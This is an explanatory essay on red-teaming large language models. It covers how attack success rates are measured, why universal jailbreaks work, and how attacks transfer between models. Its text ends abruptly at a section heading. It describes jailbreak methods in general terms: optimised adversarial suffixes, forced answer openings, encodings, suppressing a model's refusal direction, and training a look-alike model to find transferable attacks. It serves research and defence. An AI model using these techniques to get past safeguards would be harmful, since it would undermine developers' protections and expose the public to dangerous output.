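# What a few red-team failures reveal about the vulnerability of a deployed AI model

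## What can a single failed test show about a whole model?

Red teaming means attacking an AI model to find its failures before others do. With large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the attack is usually text. A tester asks for something the developer forbids, such as working malware, and rewords or disguises the request until the model helps or the tester runs out of time. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its safeguards should have prevented.

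Red teams try thousands of inputs, occasionally hundreds of thousands. A popular model has hundreds of millions of users, who could type vastly more. The red team's findings are therefore a sample, and much of their value comes from what they reveal about untested inputs.

A dispute in June 2026 centered on how much a single working attack can show about a whole AI system. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, released a model called Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the US government put it under export controls after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objected that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling such a widely used model. A later Anthropic post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), added that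 several weaker models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic was judging its own product, so these claims deserve some skepticism.

### What stands between a user and a harmful answer

A safeguard is any measure against misuse, and developers use several together. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safety work on the company's Astra model, lists refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and offline detection of abuse.

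Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests, but it works imperfectly. On OpenAI's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that reads the model's inputs and outputs and blocks the exchange if it detects something harmful. Anthropic reports that its first generation of "Constitutional Classifiers" cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The developer decides how cautious a classifier should be. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to also block many requests that are probably harmless, so an attack can get slightly past the blocking threshold and still obtain nothing dangerous.

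Monitoring works more slowly. The company searches stored conversations for patterns of misuse and can shut down an attack it finds, which is why Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for Fable 5. Monitoring may not stop an attacker's first attempt, but it may do a lot to stop an attack that is repeated a thousand times.

A test result applies to the particular set of safeguards that was tested. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models through a programming interface and did not simulate the output filters and monitoring of a finished product. Those safeguards would lower the rates he measured.

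### What one test records

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe a test as a pipeline with three parts. An attacker turns a harmful request into a prompt, and the target model answers it. A judge, human or automated, then reads the request and the answer and returns 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it did not, and every rate and forecast in the field is calculated from these scores.

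Each part of the pipeline can change the test result. A stronger attacker might break a model that a weaker one could not. The target also picks its words partly at random, so the same input can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. A single pass therefore doesn't show that the model will always resist even the input that the tester tried. An input's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour when the model answers once.

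Judges make mistakes too, and their mistakes matter most when real failures are rare. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Security Leaderboard* that when the research organisation FAR.AI checked its automated judge against human labels on 600 responses, the judge had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If the true success rate against some model were 1%, a judge with those error rates would record about 3%, and three-quarters of its recorded successes would be false. Anyone with a single recorded failure should therefore read the model's whole answer before drawing conclusions from the failure.

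Below, "request" means the harmful thing an attacker asks for, and "technique" means a way of asking that can be reused for many requests, such as a persuasive framing or an encoding. Timm and colleagues assembled 360 requests and 67 building blocks for techniques. The building blocks combine into more than 100 million distinct attacks, of which the team ran 1,500.

The attack success rate (ASR) can be the share of attempts that the judge rules successful, which is how Franco counts it. Other studies report ASR@N, the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeded. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the two figures can differ. An earlier study had put 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, and recorded a success rate of 31% with one try each. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same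 requests with no jailbreak, drew 50 answers to each with the randomness turned up, and got 83%. The judges differed somewhat, but most of the increase came from the different way of counting.

### Two models with the same score

The attack surface of a deployed system is the set of all inputs on which it fails, weighted by how likely attackers are to reach them. The attack success rate (ASR) does not measure that surface.

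A red team runs 1,000 tests on each of two models and records ten failures on each, so both have an attack success rate of 1%. Model A has ten unrelated flaws, each exposed by a different technique that worked on one request and failed on the others. Model B's failures all come from one technique, which worked on 10 of the 12 requests the team tried it on. The other 988 tests on model B produced no failures.

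Someone who learns one of the techniques that beat model A gets one forbidden answer, probably not the one they wanted, while the technique that beat model B should work on about 83% of requests. That estimate comes from only 12 requests, but if they were drawn at random, the 95% confidence interval still runs from about 55% to 95%. Only model B is of much use for a project that needs many answers in a row.

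Model B's reassuring 1% ASR reflects how the team divided its tests among techniques. An ASR is the average of the techniques' success rates, weighted by the share of tests spent on each. One technique succeeded against model B 83% of the time but made up only 1.2% of the tests, and no other technique succeeded, so the ASR was about 1%. It would have been near 50% if the team had spent 600 of its tests on that technique, and zero if nobody had thought of it. Attackers choose how often to use each technique, and they will concentrate on whatever works.

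The same pattern appears in real data. Franco attacked Claude Opus 4.8 with four families of technique. Tree search, an adaptive attack in which an attacking model revises its prompts based on the target's answers, succeeded in 8.5% of attempts. Static disguises such as encodings succeeded in only 0.17%, but they made up 70% of all attempts. The pooled success rate was 2.0%, which doesn't represent any attacker worth worrying about. Similar overall scores can also hide different weaknesses. Under tree search, the success rates against Opus 4.8 and the newer Fable 5.1 were 8.5% and 8.8% overall, but 11.4% and 1.1% on cybersecurity requests.

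Model B's one advantage is that a single repair might remove all ten failures. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Ten unrelated flaws may need ten repairs, and finding ten without a repeat suggests that more remain undiscovered. So although Model B is in more danger on the day its technique leaks, it could well be safer than the other model a month later.

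The technique that beat model B is close to a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies compares it to a recipe, as opposed to a one-off bad answer. Studies define "most" differently. Timm and colleagues require success on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain, which model B's technique would meet. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, requires answers to all eight of its target questions, in as much detail as an undefended model would give. A technique with an 83% success rate would probably fall short of that, and no attack met the requirement in over 1,700 hours of red teaming. A report that no universal jailbreak was found is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which threshold the testers used.

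### Other requests, other models, more attempts, more users

People extrapolate from red-team findings in four directions, and evidence that supports one extrapolation seldom supports another. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an attack success rate (ASR) is an estimate, so anyone reporting one has to specify what it estimates. That requires a defined population, a known way of sampling from it, and a fixed unit of counting.

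For **other requests**, the population might be every cybersecurity request that a developer's policy forbids. Testers would sample from it by a stated rule and count each request once, however many attempts it took. In practice, they mostly use whatever collection is available, which may not match the policy. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that one benchmark had classified as forbidden political activity and found only one clear violation of OpenAI's policy. Even in a large collection, the overall success rate depends on the mix of topics. Pooling tree search with one-shot persuasion, Franco measured a success rate of 5.8% for Opus 4.8 across 7,826 requests, but 26.7% on those about phishing and ransomware. Some attacks, including universal suffixes, do work on requests their makers never tried, but that is a property of those particular attacks and needs its own test.

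An attack found on one model transfers if it also works against **other models**. It is hard to estimate how often this happens because the population of models is small and changes monthly, and nobody samples from it at random. A transfer test should also specify whether it replays the same text or adapts the same technique, since these are different experiments. Franco's figures give some reason for caution about assuming transfer. Requests about developing software exploits broke Opus 4.8 in 21.9% of attempts but never broke Fable 5 or Fable 5.1, though all three models come from one company. He attacked each model afresh, so the figures compare the models' weak spots and do not measure transfer directly.

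If an input has elicitation probability p, the chance of at least one success in N independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At p = 1%, Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that 392 tries have a 98% chance of at least one success. But an attack success rate (ASR) of 1% across a set of requests does not show p for any one of them. Every request might have a 1% chance of succeeding, in which case 392 tries at each will break nearly all of them. Or one request in a hundred might always succeed and the rest never, in which case 392 tries at each will still break only 1% of them. Only repeated tries on each request, recorded request by request, can distinguish these cases. Feng and colleagues use the variation in p between requests to forecast ASR@N from small samples, and they warn that the fitted values are specific to the chosen requests, attacker, target and judge. The formula also doesn't hold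 for an attacker who learns from each refusal, because those tries are not independent.

Estimates are least certain when they are extended to **more users**. They now count harmful answers delivered across real traffic, but an ASR applies only to conversations in which somebody attacks. Suppose a service has ten million conversations a day and an ASR of 1%. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack as good as the red team's, the service gives ten harmful answers a day. If one in 100 is, it gives a thousand. The red team's data don't measure how common such attacks are. Franco argues that rates like his amount to a steady stream of harmful outputs at deployment scale. That may be right, but it depends on how many people attack and on the filters his study left out.

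### Why failures and passes count differently

A single genuine failure refutes the claim that a model is fully robust, and this inference requires no sampling theory. Chouldechova and colleagues describe red teaming used this way as an "existence proof". No number of passed tests can prove that a model is fully robust, because the next input may cause a failure.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. The original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero for most of the 12. Those results were valid, but only against weaker attackers.

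A single failed test can refute a claim of full robustness, but hardly anybody makes that claim. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, states in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. All of these systems were breakable, but one model took ten minutes of expert time to break and another, released six months later, took over seven hours.

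Passed tests can support a narrower claim, provided that it names the attacks it covers. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in their 1,500 attacks, 1,000 of which they generated at random. Zero successes in 1,000 random draws rules out, with 95% confidence, a share of universal jailbreaks above about 0.3%. But the pool held more than 100 million attacks, so even a 0.3% share would amount to some 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The pool also left out adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues excluded because of their cost. They say that failing their standard shows that a model lacks state-of-the-art security, but meeting it does not guarantee that the model is secure.

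Franco recorded 620 confirmed harmful answers from the same Fable 5. The two results are compatible because Timm and colleagues were looking for one technique that gets past the safeguards across most of a high-risk domain, while Franco was counting individual failures across ten categories of harm, including under adaptive attacks. Several teams had tested for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic still thought someone would probably find one eventually.

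## Why does one attack work against many different requests?

Model B was hypothetical, but since 2023 researchers have built real techniques like the one that beat it. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) looked for adversarial suffixes, which are short strings, usually gibberish, that make a model answer a harmful request when added to the end of it.

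A computer search produced the strings. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. The search adjusted the suffix to raise the probability that the model would begin its answer by agreeing to help, and it scored only that opening. Zou and colleagues ran the search on 25 harmful requests together to find one suffix that would work for all of them.

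They then tried the finished suffix on 100 requests that the search had not used. It worked on 98% of them against Vicuna-7B and on 84% against Llama 2 7B Chat, both small open models. On the 25 requests used in the search, the success rates were 100% and 88%. A suffix that exploited quirks of those 25 requests would have done much worse on new ones, so the weakness must lie in something that the requests share. With only 100 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the 84% figure is about 76% to 90%. All the requests came from AdvBench, a benchmark that the team built itself, and real attackers may ask for other things.

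A shared suffix could even work better than a tailored one. When Zou and colleagues made a separate suffix for each request, the attack on Llama 2 succeeded for only 56% of requests, while the shared suffix succeeded for 84% of new requests.

Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, went further and made each suffix from a single request. They made 50 suffixes this way, one for each of 50 requests, and tried every suffix on every request. On Llama 2, suffixes worked on the requests they were made from 34% of the time, while the best suffix worked on 88% of all the requests. On the newer Llama 3, the figures were 2% and 18%. Fewer than one suffix in ten generalised especially well. The best suffix was chosen using the same 50 requests it was scored on, so its scores are somewhat inflated.

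According to Huang and colleagues, a suffix can do worse on its own request than on the others partly because the search usually stops far from the best possible string, so each suffix's strength depends on luck. When they reran the search from ten random starting points, the suffixes varied widely in strength. Some source requests also produced reliably stronger suffixes than others. A red team that tried each suffix only on its own request would have recorded 34% on Llama 2 and might have counted the 88% suffix as a failure.

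Plain suffixes had mostly stopped working on commercial models by 2025. Huang and colleagues found that suffixes made on Llama 3 succeeded 2% of the time on GPT-4o and 0% on GPT-4. With a modified search called IRIS, which directly targets the model's refusal mechanism, they found a fixed text that worked on 76% of requests to GPT-4o. Neither model is current at the end of 2026. The closest evidence on a recent model is that Franco's static disguises, which were not optimised suffixes, almost never worked against Opus 4.8. Individual strings evidently go out of date, but that doesn't explain why a single string could ever work on most requests.

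### Conflicting goals and gaps in safety training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces jailbreaks to two flaws in how developers train models. One is "competing objectives". A chatbot learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. In one family of techniques, the attacker asks the model to begin its answer with a fixed, innocent-looking phrase. Omitting the phrase would disobey a harmless instruction, and once the model has written it, a refusal is very unlikely to follow. The choice of phrase mattered, since GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers when Wei and colleagues substituted a plain greeting.

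They called the other flaw "mismatched generalization". Models learn language from an enormous range of text but learn to refuse from a much narrower range. A model may therefore understand a request in an obscure encoding without having learned to refuse requests written that way.

Neither flaw has much to do with the subject of the request, so a technique that exploits one should work about as well for malware as for poisons. Wei and colleagues tested this by designing new techniques around the two flaws and trying them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which were leading models in spring 2023. The techniques obtained answers to all 32 requests drawn from the developers' own red teaming, the kind of example that had informed the models' safety training. When the researchers added 317 requests that both models refused when asked plainly, the success rate stayed above 96%.

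Wei and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks are inherent to current training methods rather than isolated accidents. Their evidence supports the slightly weaker claim that both flaws existed in the models of 2023 and that knowing about them helped people find attacks. It doesn't show that every jailbreak comes from one of the two, and the categories are so broad that almost any jailbreak could be assigned to one afterwards. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two flaws as a prominent hypothesis and said the specific reasons for failure were not understood well enough.

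Mismatched generalisation may limit what tests of individual techniques can show. A developer can add encodings to the safety training one at a time, but the number of possible combinations of disguises grows much faster than the number of training examples. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that techniques a model resists individually can succeed together, because the combination is further from anything in its safety training. If so, a model's resistance to each of Timm and colleagues' building blocks would be weak evidence that it can resist attacks combining them.

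### The first few words of an answer

The suffix search of 2023 rewarded nothing except an agreeable opening, and yet harmful content followed. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, explain why the opening was enough. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

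Training can make harmful answers very rare by reducing only the probability of a harmful opening. If that probability is 0.1%, and the probability of a harmful continuation after that opening is 90%, the model will give a harmful answer about once in 1,100 tries and will look safe in most tests. Any technique that guarantees the harmful opening will raise the rate to 90%, whatever the request.

Real models came close to this. Qi and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat 330 harmful requests, and 96.1% of its answers began with one of two stock phrases of refusal. The version of Llama 2 that had not yet had safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its answers with about five words of apology and refusal, the rate fell to 2.1%, so those words alone provided much of the apparent benefit of safety training.

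Qi and colleagues also found the reverse. When they started the safety-trained model's response with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens. A token-by-token comparison with the version without safety training showed that the two models differed most in the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much less after that.

A model with this weakness may still have information it could use to stop. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models' internal states differ more clearly between harmful and harmless answers as the answer gets longer, even while the model keeps writing. This difference was much easier to detect at the special tokens that mark the start of a model's turn than in the words of the answer.

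Safety training also doesn't have to be shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged training method with a standard one on three models, and measured how strongly each method suppressed unsafe text at every position in an answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the staged method suppressed it 2.7 times as strongly as the standard one. So Qi and colleagues' account describes how models were usually trained in a particular period, and we would have to measure how far it applies to any given current model.

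### A shared refusal signal

Another way to look for a common cause is to examine what happens inside a model when it refuses. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called an activation, which researchers treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the activations for 128 harmful requests and for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

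r = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless)

They call the result, r, the refusal direction. The further an activation lies along r, the more likely the model is to refuse.

Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in all 13 open models they studied, which had up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing it from a model's activations made the model answer harmful requests it had previously refused. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

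If requests about fraud, weapons and malware all trigger refusal through the same signal, then an input that weakens the signal should work for all of them. Arditi and colleagues tested this by adding one suffix to 128 harmful requests to Qwen 1.8B Chat, a very small model. The suffix reduced the refusal signal to about the level of a harmless request, while random text of the same length left it high. This happened because the parts of the network that contribute most to the signal, which normally attend to the request, attended to the suffix instead. The content of the request then had much less influence on whether the model refused, so the same suffix could work on many different requests.

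That experiment covered one suffix and one model, and Arditi and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold for larger proprietary models. Huang and colleagues provide a second test with IRIS, which adds a penalty to the suffix search so that it favours strings that suppress the refusal direction. With a suffix made for each request, the attack's success rate on Llama 3 rose from 2% to 58%. Some of this gain came from also changing the target answer that the search aimed for, but the penalty alone raised the rate to about 50%. Suppressing the refusal direction would probably not have helped so much if suffixes worked through an unrelated mechanism.

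A universal jailbreak becomes less effective when the kind of request changes, but in the IRIS experiments its success rate fell by less than a quarter. Huang and colleagues tested their suffixes on AdvBench and on HarmBench, a separate collection of requests. The success rate was 90% on AdvBench and 88% on HarmBench for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it fell from 86% to 73% for GPT-4o mini and from 54% to 43% for o1-mini.

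Later work weakens the claim that a single direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found families of directions that control refusal, spanning up to five dimensions, in every model it tested. Five dimensions is still very few for a behaviour that has to cover every kind of harm.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Some concerned safety, such as refusals of hate speech and help with crime, while others did not, such as refusals of questions too vague to answer. The directions differed considerably, with a typical cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Even so, adding any of them to the activations made the model refuse more requests of every kind, in much the same way. Removing the safety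 direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the model still declined 30% to 50% of the requests it should decline for other reasons. The original finding still holds where it matters for red teaming, because the safety refusals that attackers want to get past share a mechanism.

Detecting a harmful request and refusing it also seem to be separate steps. *Minionese* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. A safeguard that reads the harmfulness signal might therefore catch attacks that the model fails to refuse.

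The most serious challenge comes from *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025), which compared attack methods and found that they exploit different features inside the model, not all of which are captured by simple directions. This finding is compatible with the rest of the evidence. One technique can work on many requests because the model uses a common mechanism to refuse them, but two techniques may interfere with that mechanism in different ways, so a repair that stops one may do nothing about the other.

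### What predicts whether a suffix will work

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues ran the largest study of this question, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, June 2026). On each of four open models, they generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model.

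For each pair they measured how far the suffix moved the model away from refusal. If a is the activation for the request alone and a′ is the activation for the request with the suffix, then

push = a · r − a′ · r

where r is the refusal direction and the dot measures how far an activation extends along it. A stronger push went with a higher chance of success on all four models. An increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 35 on Llama 2 and by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2, where few suffixes worked at all.

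Ball and colleagues also measured how close in meaning each request was to the one that had produced the suffix. This similarity explained at most about 5% of the variation in success, and practically none on Vicuna. A statistical model built from the push and two other internal measurements explained between 19% and 69%. A red team that uses a suffix to break a model on one topic, such as fraud, therefore has little reason to think that the vulnerability is limited to related topics.

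The request still matters, because many suffixes worked on some requests and very few on others. Once Ball and colleagues accounted for the push, requests that initially triggered a weaker refusal signal were easier to break on three of the four models, and on Vicuna this was the strongest predictor. A similar effect could help explain why Franco's success rates varied so much between topics, though he had no access to the internal signals of the models he tested.

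Predicting success from the push is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers measure the push on the same suffix and request whose outcome they want to predict, and a model whose refusal signal has just collapsed is naturally about to comply. Changing the push deliberately is a better test. When Ball and colleagues altered the search on Llama 3.2 to favour suffixes with a stronger push, successes rose from 552 to 855 out of 40,000 pairs at the best setting, but the heaviest weightings did worse than no weighting. This supports a modest causal role for the push. IRIS achieved a much bigger improvement with a related idea, so the details of the search must matter a lot.

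An outside red team attacking a closed model cannot make any of these measurements, because they require access to the model's activations. The four models were also small, with at most 13 billion parameters. The negative finding about meaning is the easiest to apply in practice, since any red team can test a working attack on an unrelated request.

### Does repairing one failure repair the others?

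If many failures have the same cause, training a model against a few of them should make the rest less likely. Qi and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 7B Chat. To teach the model to recover from a bad start, they trained it on 256 examples of answers that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. The examples contained no adversarial suffixes or unusual sampling settings.

Three kinds of attack became weaker at once. With five harmful tokens already in place, the success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. The suffix attack on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 19.0%, and an attack that varies the randomness settings until the model complies fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. The model's general usefulness barely changed, with its win rate against a reference model going from 51.8% to 49.5%. The drops in attack success are good evidence that shallow refusal contributed to all three vulnerabilities. It was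 evidently not the only cause for suffix attacks, since about one in five still worked.

A developer who has just learned of a jailbreak usually has only a few examples of it and knows little about its cause. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested defences in this situation, giving each one a single successful example of each of six published attack strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, keeping the style of the attack but changing the harmful request. The most effective defence used these imitations to train a classifier that screens inputs.

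The classifier cut the success rate of the six strategies by an average of 99.6% across three target models, on requests it had not been trained on. It cut the success rate of altered versions of those strategies by 93.6%. Of every 1,000 attacks of each kind that used to succeed, about four using the original strategies and 64 using the altered ones would still get through.

The altered attacks behind the second figure were unseen only in a limited sense. For the strategy that hides requests in a cipher, the classifier was trained on some codes and tested on a different one. All six strategies appeared in the training data, so neither figure measures protection against a seventh. Anthropic's figure for its repair after the Amazon report is comparable to the 99.6%, since it concerns a technique the company already knew about.

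Peng and colleagues' other defences show that the type of repair matters as much as the type of failure. In one defence, a language model wrote text-matching rules to catch attacks. With one example per attack strategy, these rules cut the success of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on altered versions than the classifier did. A repair can therefore fail because the developer blocked the wording of an attack and left the weakness in place, so a failed repair doesn't prove that the original failures were unrelated.

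The imitations were also essential. Without them, attacks succeeded against the trained classifier 12% of the time, averaged over familiar and altered versions, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. This method changes the request while keeping the attack, which should work only if the two are separable, so its success is further evidence that they are.

Peng and colleagues did not test attackers who know how the defence works, and they warn that such attackers might design around it. Published defences did badly against the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues, so the 93.6% is probably optimistic for a determined opponent. Peng and colleagues also point out that a quick repair offers little protection when a single harmful answer could do serious damage before anyone notices it.

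Newer studies have tried to stop attacks that are more than variants of known ones. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) used two or three known methods at a time to train a model to recognise the basic operations that make up an attack, such as changing the structure of a text or inserting noise. Four other methods, built from different operations, then succeeded less than 10% of the time. The model resisted new attacks better when they shared operations with the training attacks.

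Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) offer a reason in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*. They broke existing attacks down into a dictionary of reusable skills and found that they could describe later attacks as combinations of a few earlier skills. The more skills the dictionary contained, the better it accounted for attacks outside it. Training on varied combinations of skills made models substantially more robust to unseen attacks, including ones that unfold over several turns of conversation. Covering more skills was key to this, and more data alone was not enough.

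Other recent papers are more pessimistic about existing defences. *DoubtProbe* (2026) argues that coverage is the core limitation of detectors trained on known attacks, because nobody can list all possible jailbreaks in advance. *Steering Beyond the Support*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, similarly reports that defences that adjust a model's activations fail on attacks outside their training set. Both papers propose their own methods, which creates some incentive to emphasise the weaknesses of existing ones.

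Repairs generalise fairly well to new requests and new combinations of familiar tricks, but poorly to tricks that nobody included in the repair. The optimists and pessimists disagree less than it appears, and mostly about how often attackers invent a trick that isn't a combination of old ones. Dabas and colleagues' results suggest that such tricks have been uncommon among published attacks. But researchers who publish attacks read each other's work, and an attacker who has been studying one particular product may work differently.

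### Which failures point to a wider weakness?

A failure most likely belongs to a large class if the part of the input that caused it is unrelated to the subject of the request. Suffixes, forced openings and unusual encodings all fit this description. A team can check directly by trying the same technique on, say, five more requests drawn at random from the domain it cares about. A technique that works on 75% of requests would fail on all five only about once in 1,000 times. One that works on 10% would succeed on three or more less than 1% of the time. Five extra tests are too few to measure the success rate precisely, but they are usually enough to distinguish a universal jailbreak from a one-off success.

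The team should use varied requests, since IRIS succeeded less often on HarmBench than on AdvBench. They should also be requests that the model refuses when asked plainly. Otherwise the team may credit the technique with answers that the model would have given without it.

Sometimes the class consists of requests instead. If several unrelated techniques all succeed on requests about one topic and fail elsewhere, the model probably has a weak refusal signal for that topic, or its developer never trained it to refuse those requests. Opus 4.8's trouble with exploit development in Franco's tests may be such a weakness. Testers can check for one by keeping the topic and changing the technique. The repair is different too, because blocking any one technique would leave the others working on that topic.

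A failure looks isolated if it disappears when either the request or the technique changes. Many optimised suffixes produce failures like this, since fewer than one in ten of those made by Huang and colleagues were strong universal attacks. A failure also looks isolated if the request was so ambiguous that the model plausibly misread it, or if the harmful answer never recurred on the same input, although this may only mean that the probability of eliciting it is low.

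An isolated string can still come from a method that produces universal ones. The same search produced Huang and colleagues' weak suffixes and their 88% suffix, and an attacker can repeat it as often as they like. A red team that finds a failure with an automated method should therefore test a batch of that method's outputs across many requests before calling the failure isolated.

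## Do failures found on one model appear in others?

A red team that breaks one model needs to know which other models have the same weakness. So does an attacker, who can develop an attack privately on an open model before trying it on a commercial product whose provider bans attackers it catches.

Transfer between models became a practical worry in 2023, when Zou and colleagues found that suffixes they had built on small open models also worked on commercial ones. But *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) found that transfer was inconsistent. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that a single attempt with the suffix method succeeded 98% of the time on GPT-3.5, 13% on GPT-4o and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4. Someone who tested only one of these models could therefore misjudge how well suffixes transfer.

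There was a similar dispute over attacks on vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. An attacker can adjust an image until the model that sees it answers harmful requests. *When Do Universal Image Jailbreaks Transfer Between Vision-Language Models?* tested such images on more than 40 open models. The images worked on the models used to make them but almost never on others, even when the two models shared a vision component or a language model. Some images did transfer between models with the same pretraining and starting point but slightly different later data, and some transferred between saved versions of one model. Both exceptions matter to a developer who updates a product every few weeks.

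*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proposes that whether an attack transfers depends on whether it targets the input or a model's internal representations. Two models can give the same outputs for the same inputs while representing those inputs differently, so an attack on the input exploits something the models share, while an attack on representations exploits something specific to one of them. In the experiments, attacks on representations succeeded against image classifiers and language models but did not transfer. Between vision-language models, they could transfer if the models' internal geometries were similar enough. In a vision-language model, a separate network converts each image into the language model's internal format, so an optimised image may behave more like an attack on representations than like a text attack.

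Image attacks have improved since then. Optimised images tend to overfit to one model, but newer methods that limit this have produced images that work on several. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) describes images, built on an open model, that got past the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The earlier attacks therefore failed to transfer because of the methods of the time as well as the models.

### Similar models share weaknesses

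In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) looked for what predicts jailbreak transfer between language models. They applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests, producing more than 10,000 prompts, and sampled ten answers to each prompt from 20 open models. The models came from three families and had between 0.5 billion and 70 billion parameters.

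The researchers measured how similar two models were without using any harmful text. Each model processed about 10,000 ordinary prompts, and for every prompt they found the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. Two models count as similar if these sets of 100 largely overlap.

A jailbreak was more likely to transfer the more similar the two models were and the more reliably it worked on the first. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) called the correlation with similarity loose, though it was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. No pair of highly similar models had low transfer. A jailbreak found on one model is therefore a good reason to worry about similar models, but a lack of similarity does little to rule out transfer.

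To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues made the models in each of three pairs more alike. They trained the smaller model to imitate the larger one's answers to harmless instructions. The training data also included refusals, so that the smaller model would keep its safeguards, but it contained no jailbreaks. In the pair that changed most, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Few of the original pairs had scored above 0.5.

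After this training, jailbreaks that reliably beat the student also beat the teacher more often. The 33 techniques were no more effective against the teacher than before, because neither they nor the teacher had changed. The training changed which techniques beat the student, and this made the student a better guide to the teacher's weaknesses. For example, one role-play prompt worked very well on the student, Qwen 2.5 7B, but the teacher, Llama 3.1 8B, resisted it. After the researchers trained Qwen on Llama's answers, the prompt hardly worked on Qwen either, so it was no longer a jailbreak that beat the student but failed to transfer to the teacher.

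A second experiment gives better evidence of a causal effect. The researchers optimised new suffixes on each student before and after its training, and the suffixes from the trained students broke the teachers more often. Angell described the gain as marginal for the smallest pair and roughly 50% or more for the larger ones. A company that sells access to a closed model can't easily prevent this, because the attacker needs only the model's harmless answers.

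Transfer also depended on the kind of attack. Persona attacks, which give the model a character to play or a reason to help, transferred far more often than ciphers, which disguise the text of the request. Angell and colleagues think this is because persona attacks use natural language, which acts on representations that models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of one model. Another explanation, which Angell mentioned in his talk, is that ciphers often garble the request so badly that the model misunderstands it and gives a harmless answer. But persona attacks don't always transfer. The role-play prompt that succeeded on Qwen worked very well on only three to six of the 20 models.

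Even models with the same training do not fail on exactly the same prompts. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared 150 models. A second model with the same training recipe was on average 93% as vulnerable to the tenth of prompts that worked best against the first, and a model with a different recipe was 92% as vulnerable. But much of this agreement came from the attack template and the type of harm. Adjusting for both reduced the correlation between two models' vulnerabilities to 0.42 for the same recipe and 0.37 for different ones. A red team can therefore expect a good template to transfer to another model with the same training more reliably than any particular prompt will.

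### Transfer to commercial models

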